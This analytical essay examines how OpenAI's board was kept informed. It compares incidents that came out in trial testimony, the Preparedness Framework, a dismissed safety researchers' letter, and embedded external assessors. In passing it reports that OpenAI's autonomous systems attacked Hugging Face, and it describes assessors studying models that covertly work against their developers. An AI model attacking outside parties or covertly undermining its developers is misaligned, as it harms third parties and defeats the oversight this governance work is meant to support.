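| Incident | Who held the information | What management told the board | How directors learned more | Evidence | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of ChatGPT | Altman and almost certainly Brockman | Nothing before the launch | Twitter | Strong: Toner and Zilis testified to it | ChatGPT was a research project built on an existing model |
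| Nathan Labenz's warning about GPT-4 | Staff running the outside tests | That the model was strong; it also gave a demonstration | Labenz told one director | Moderate on the model, weak on the conversation | No direct reply to him |
| Three GPT-4 enhancements | The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) | Altman said the DSB had approved all three | Toner asked for the documentation and found one approval | Fairly good that he was wrong, weak that he knew it | Altman says he was not trying to deceive the board |
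| Microsoft's test in India | Microsoft, some OpenAI staff and probably Altman | Nothing | An employee asked McCauley about it | Strong that it happened, circumstantial on what Altman knew | No specific explanation from Altman |
| Legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo | Altman, Murati and Kwon | Nothing, as far as is known | Sutskever passed on Murati's screenshots | Strong that Altman's and Kwon's accounts differed, weak on why | "Not a big deal" |

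McCauley's testimony slightly strengthens the journalists' accounts of the three enhancements. She was at the meeting, and in the deposition extracts that Heath published, she accepted under oath that Altman had made the claim, although the lawyer supplied the wording. She didn't say how many approvals the paperwork showed, so Toner and the reporters are still the only sources for that number.

Reports also conflict on how Toner heard about ChatGPT's release, though in both versions she didn't hear from management. Robertson and colleagues report her testimony that she saw screenshots on Twitter. According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which carries a Business Insider report on the same deposition, she first learned of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. She may have described both, or a reporter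 may have confused the launch with the test in India, which McCauley heard about in much the same way.

### Four failures that people call misleading the board

Altman failed to tell the directors about the ChatGPT launch, which he knew about, but he is not reported to have told them anything untrue. Silence can still mislead people by leaving a false impression. If Altman knew of the India test, it is fair to complain that his silence misled the directors, because he seems to have been briefing them on the DSB's decisions at the same meeting.

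Altman's claim about the three enhancements was a false assurance, which is more damaging than silence because a director who has been told that everything passed is less likely to check than one who has heard nothing about a review. Toner deserves credit for checking anyway.

Sometimes management itself may not know. That was largely Labenz's complaint about GPT-4, and it is unclear whether his reports reached Altman. If Altman hadn't heard about the test in India either, it would be wrong to call his silence dishonest, though he would still be responsible for running a company in which such news didn't reach the chief executive.

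The GPT-4 Turbo incident was a dispute between executives that the directors heard about second-hand. When a lawyer asked McCauley whether Altman's misstatement of the legal advice had contributed to the firing, she said yes, "that we saw screenshots to that effect." The screenshots showed part of an exchange between other people. They gave the directors a reason to question Altman and Kwon, but this was not a case of Altman misinforming the board.

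These differences affect how well Altman can defend his denials. Asked at the trial whether he had misled people in business, he said, "I do not think so," according to the German broadcaster DW. If misleading people means telling them something false, he can defend that answer in the cases of ChatGPT and India. It is much harder to defend in the case of the three enhancements, unless he was denying only deliberate deception.

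McCauley made a broader accusation, that employees were copying Altman's behaviour and had developed "a culture of lying". If she was right, the directors could not safely have relied on other executives' word instead of his. But this evidence is also second-hand, because she said that people had reported it to her.

### How the directors found out

The directors found out about most of these matters through people who happened to tell them. Twitter users posted about ChatGPT, an outside tester sought out a director, an employee stopped McCauley after a meeting, and Murati gave screenshots to Sutskever. D'Angelo discovered that Altman owned the Startup Fund after other people raised questions at a dinner. A director learned the truth from a document she had asked for in only one case, that of the three enhancements.

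None of this information came through a reporting system that the board had set up. McCauley might not have heard about India that day if she had left the meeting with someone else.

The incidents can't show how often management kept the board properly informed, because witnesses in a lawsuit are rarely asked about briefings that went well and Musk's lawyers were looking for failures. The list also leaves out anything the directors never discovered. But a board that learns of a breached safety review through a chance conversation has good reason to wonder what else it has missed. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, McCauley testified that the directors' job was to oversee the for-profit company, and that "our primary way to do that was being called into question".

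### The case against the directors

The independent directors may have been uninformed because they did too little to inform themselves. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, pursued this possibility in her questions to Sutskever. He testified that he had not interacted often with Toner or McCauley in 2023 before he raised his concerns about Altman. He saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met. He didn't think Toner had attended every meeting in person, and couldn't confirm that McCauley had. He believed Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time. Both seemed to him to have "some familiarity" with OpenAI's operations, but he found it hard to judge.

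This is weak evidence of neglect, since directors can attend meetings by video and few part-time directors spend much time at the company. But absence from the office matters more when a board depends on chance conversations, because directors who are rarely there have fewer of them.

A stronger criticism is that the directors had not required management to report launches or breaches, and the director who heard Labenz's warning had not tried GPT-4. Altman could reasonably have taken their silence to mean they were content with what he chose to tell them. On this reading, the board was inexperienced and poorly organised, and later mistook the resulting gaps in what it knew for deceit.

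That explains ChatGPT well, and much of what went wrong with Labenz. It could also explain India, if Altman didn't know about the test or thought it too minor to mention. It doesn't explain the three enhancements. The directors could have been more diligent, but they didn't cause Altman to give them the wrong number.

These directors could also stop a bad idea when they heard about it in time. Toner testified that Altman wanted to contribute several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a former congressman whom he expected to rejoin the board. She, McCauley and D'Angelo told Altman that this seemed very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea. Toner saw the proposal as a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence". The episode also counts slightly in Altman's favour, because he planned to use his own money and could have said nothing.

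The directors were probably uninformed mostly because nobody was required to inform them, and they share the blame for that. Altman also gave them incorrect information on one important occasion.

### Four checks and what they would have caught

The board could have asked for the DSB's decisions directly, required management to report launches and breaches, hired staff of its own, or given outside assessors a way to report to it.

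| Incident | DSB decisions sent to directors | Duty to report launches and breaches | Board's own staff | Outside assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Only if the DSB reviewed it | Yes | Probably | Unlikely |
| Labenz's warning | Unlikely | No | Probably | Yes, if they could report to the board |
| Three enhancements | Yes | No | Probably | Only with access to DSB records |
| Test in India | Not on their own | Yes, if the person responsible knew | Possibly | Only with access to deployment records or staff |
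| GPT-4 Turbo | Only the fact of the review | Probably not | Possibly | Only with access to messages or staff |

Sending the DSB's decisions to the directors when they went to Altman would have taken little work, because the paperwork already existed. The directors would have known before the meeting that only one enhancement had approval. But this check would have missed the test in India, because Microsoft didn't seek the DSB's approval and there was no decision to send. To notice that test, the directors would also have needed a list of every place where people outside the two companies were using the model. For GPT-4 Turbo, they would have learned that the model had gone through the DSB, but not that Altman and Kwon had given Murati different accounts of whether it had to.

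If OpenAI had been required to report launches to the board, a one-paragraph report would have covered ChatGPT. A duty to report breaches would have covered the test in India, provided that it applied to someone who knew about the test. If it had applied only to Altman and he hadn't heard about the test, the board would still have depended on the employee who spoke to McCauley. Extending the duty to the OpenAI staff who handled DSB reviews would have been safer, since they were more likely to notice a missing review.

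Such a rule cannot make a dishonest executive report a breach, but it removes his discretion over which breaches to report. Altman could not defend his silence by saying that he thought the test in India was too minor to mention, so the directors would need to establish only whether he knew about it. A rule about breaches would probably not have covered GPT-4 Turbo, because Murati made sure that the review took place. It could cover such cases if it also required staff to report serious disagreements over whether a model needed review.

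One or two staff working for the directors, not for Altman, could have made checks that no written rule requires, such as trying Labenz's requests on GPT-4, calling other testers and asking Kwon what he had said. They would also have had the time that part-time directors lacked.

But the benefit of giving the board its own staff is harder to predict, because it would have depended on whom they spoke to and what they thought to ask. They would have needed a right to see documents and talk to employees, or management would have controlled their information too. In autumn 2023, the directors also feared that Altman would learn of their inquiries. Staff would have faced the same problem, although someone who asks questions every week attracts less attention than a director who suddenly calls.

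OpenAI already used outside assessors in 2022, and it writes that it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4. But assessors would not find out by testing a model how many enhancements the DSB had approved, whether Microsoft had asked permission for a test, or what a lawyer had told Altman.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about more recent models. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model, so evaluators should work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo was seeking that role for itself, but three of the five incidents support its argument, because they were about whether people followed a procedure and described it accurately.

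Labenz's case was different because he, an outsider, found a problem and told a director. He needed a recognised right to report to the board and to keep his access while the board looked into his report.

### Reports to the board after the firing

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, adopted in December 2023, an internal safety advisory group would send its recommendations to the board as well as to Altman. A chief executive would find it harder to misreport a recommendation that the directors also received. If the framework had existed a year earlier and covered the three enhancements, it might have prevented that mistake.

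Under such a system, management still controls much of what reaches the directors. Its employees run the tests and write the reports, and an internal group decides what to recommend. The directors can compare Altman's summary with the group's, but they cannot tell from either what the employees left out. OpenAI has since revised the framework and described the April 2025 release of its o3 and o4-mini reasoning models as the first launch under Version 2, so the routine announced in 2023 may have changed.

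The board also formed a Safety and Security Committee in 2024, while OpenAI was training a successor to GPT-4. According to GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*, the committee was meant to advise the board on the risks of powerful AI. Such a committee gives some directors a reason to follow those risks closely and gives employees an obvious place to take a concern. Boeing created a similar committee after its crashes. But if the committee hears only from management, it has the same problem a full board would.

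### The dismissed researchers' letter

In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and had just been dismissed by management, wrote to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the way the company had handled their dismissals was making former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations.

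Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, during an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during this investigation, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Mikita Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring and, according to the letter, was discussing this work with board members and senior executives. Jasmine Wang, who was authorised to access an executive's email, accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

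OpenAI, however, wrote that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Huo (2026) reports that the researchers said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company disputes. The letter itself is more cautious, and its main complaint is that behaviour OpenAI had treated as normal suddenly became grounds for dismissal.

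The two sides therefore disagree about whether the rules were clear at the time, at least for contact with outsiders. The written policies from that summer, and any approvals from managers, would help settle this. A company is entitled to protect confidential information, and the researchers' account of their own conduct naturally favours them.

The dismissals could affect what the board learns even if OpenAI was right about all three. Balesni's contact with board members suggests that at least some employees could speak to directors without going through Altman. But people tend to talk less when they cannot tell which conversations might get them fired. The letter also mentions rumours that the researchers had shared a board-level memo, though they say nobody at OpenAI ever put that allegation to them. Such rumours may make employees wary of handling anything connected with the board.

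The three researchers' case resembles that of Labenz, because a director lost a useful source when he was removed from the GPT-4 tests. The Safety and Security Committee can avoid a similar loss by considering what the researchers wrote about outside auditors separately from whether they broke the rules.

### The embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its work from inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". The principles OpenAI published later that month included time to fix problems before findings were published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

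OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' public reports. By Apollo's account, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask it to remove evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this freedom to discuss its own limits essential to the project. Six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months as part of it.

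The redactions are a bigger problem for the public than for the board. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, but it can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. Labenz had no such rights in 2022, so the staff who removed him were able to end his contact with the board by calling him indiscreet.

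OpenAI has more influence over the board's information through what it lets the assessors see. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and covers a handful of models and selected internal evaluations. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree and must also approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so the directors will at least know where its access fell short.

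The assessors' subjects are also narrow. Apollo will study whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and Transluce will review tests of alignment, meaning how well models do what their developers intend. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. This work is valuable, but none of it is an audit of whether OpenAI follows its release procedures. Judging by these descriptions, an assessor would probably not notice a partner's unapproved test or a false report about three approvals.

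Outside researchers have criticised the limits on assessors' contact with employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Kwon's reply to Murati about GPT-4 Turbo was a Slack message, which assessors under that restriction could not have read.

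OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees outside an approved list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak had reason to be bitter, but Transluce, which agreed to the terms, describes its access in a way that supports his account.

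The rules for informal conversations matter most for incidents like the one in India. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. So an employee who wanted to report an unapproved test without management finding out about the report would do better to use the anonymous hotline the board set up in 2024, or to speak to a director, as the employee who stopped McCauley did.
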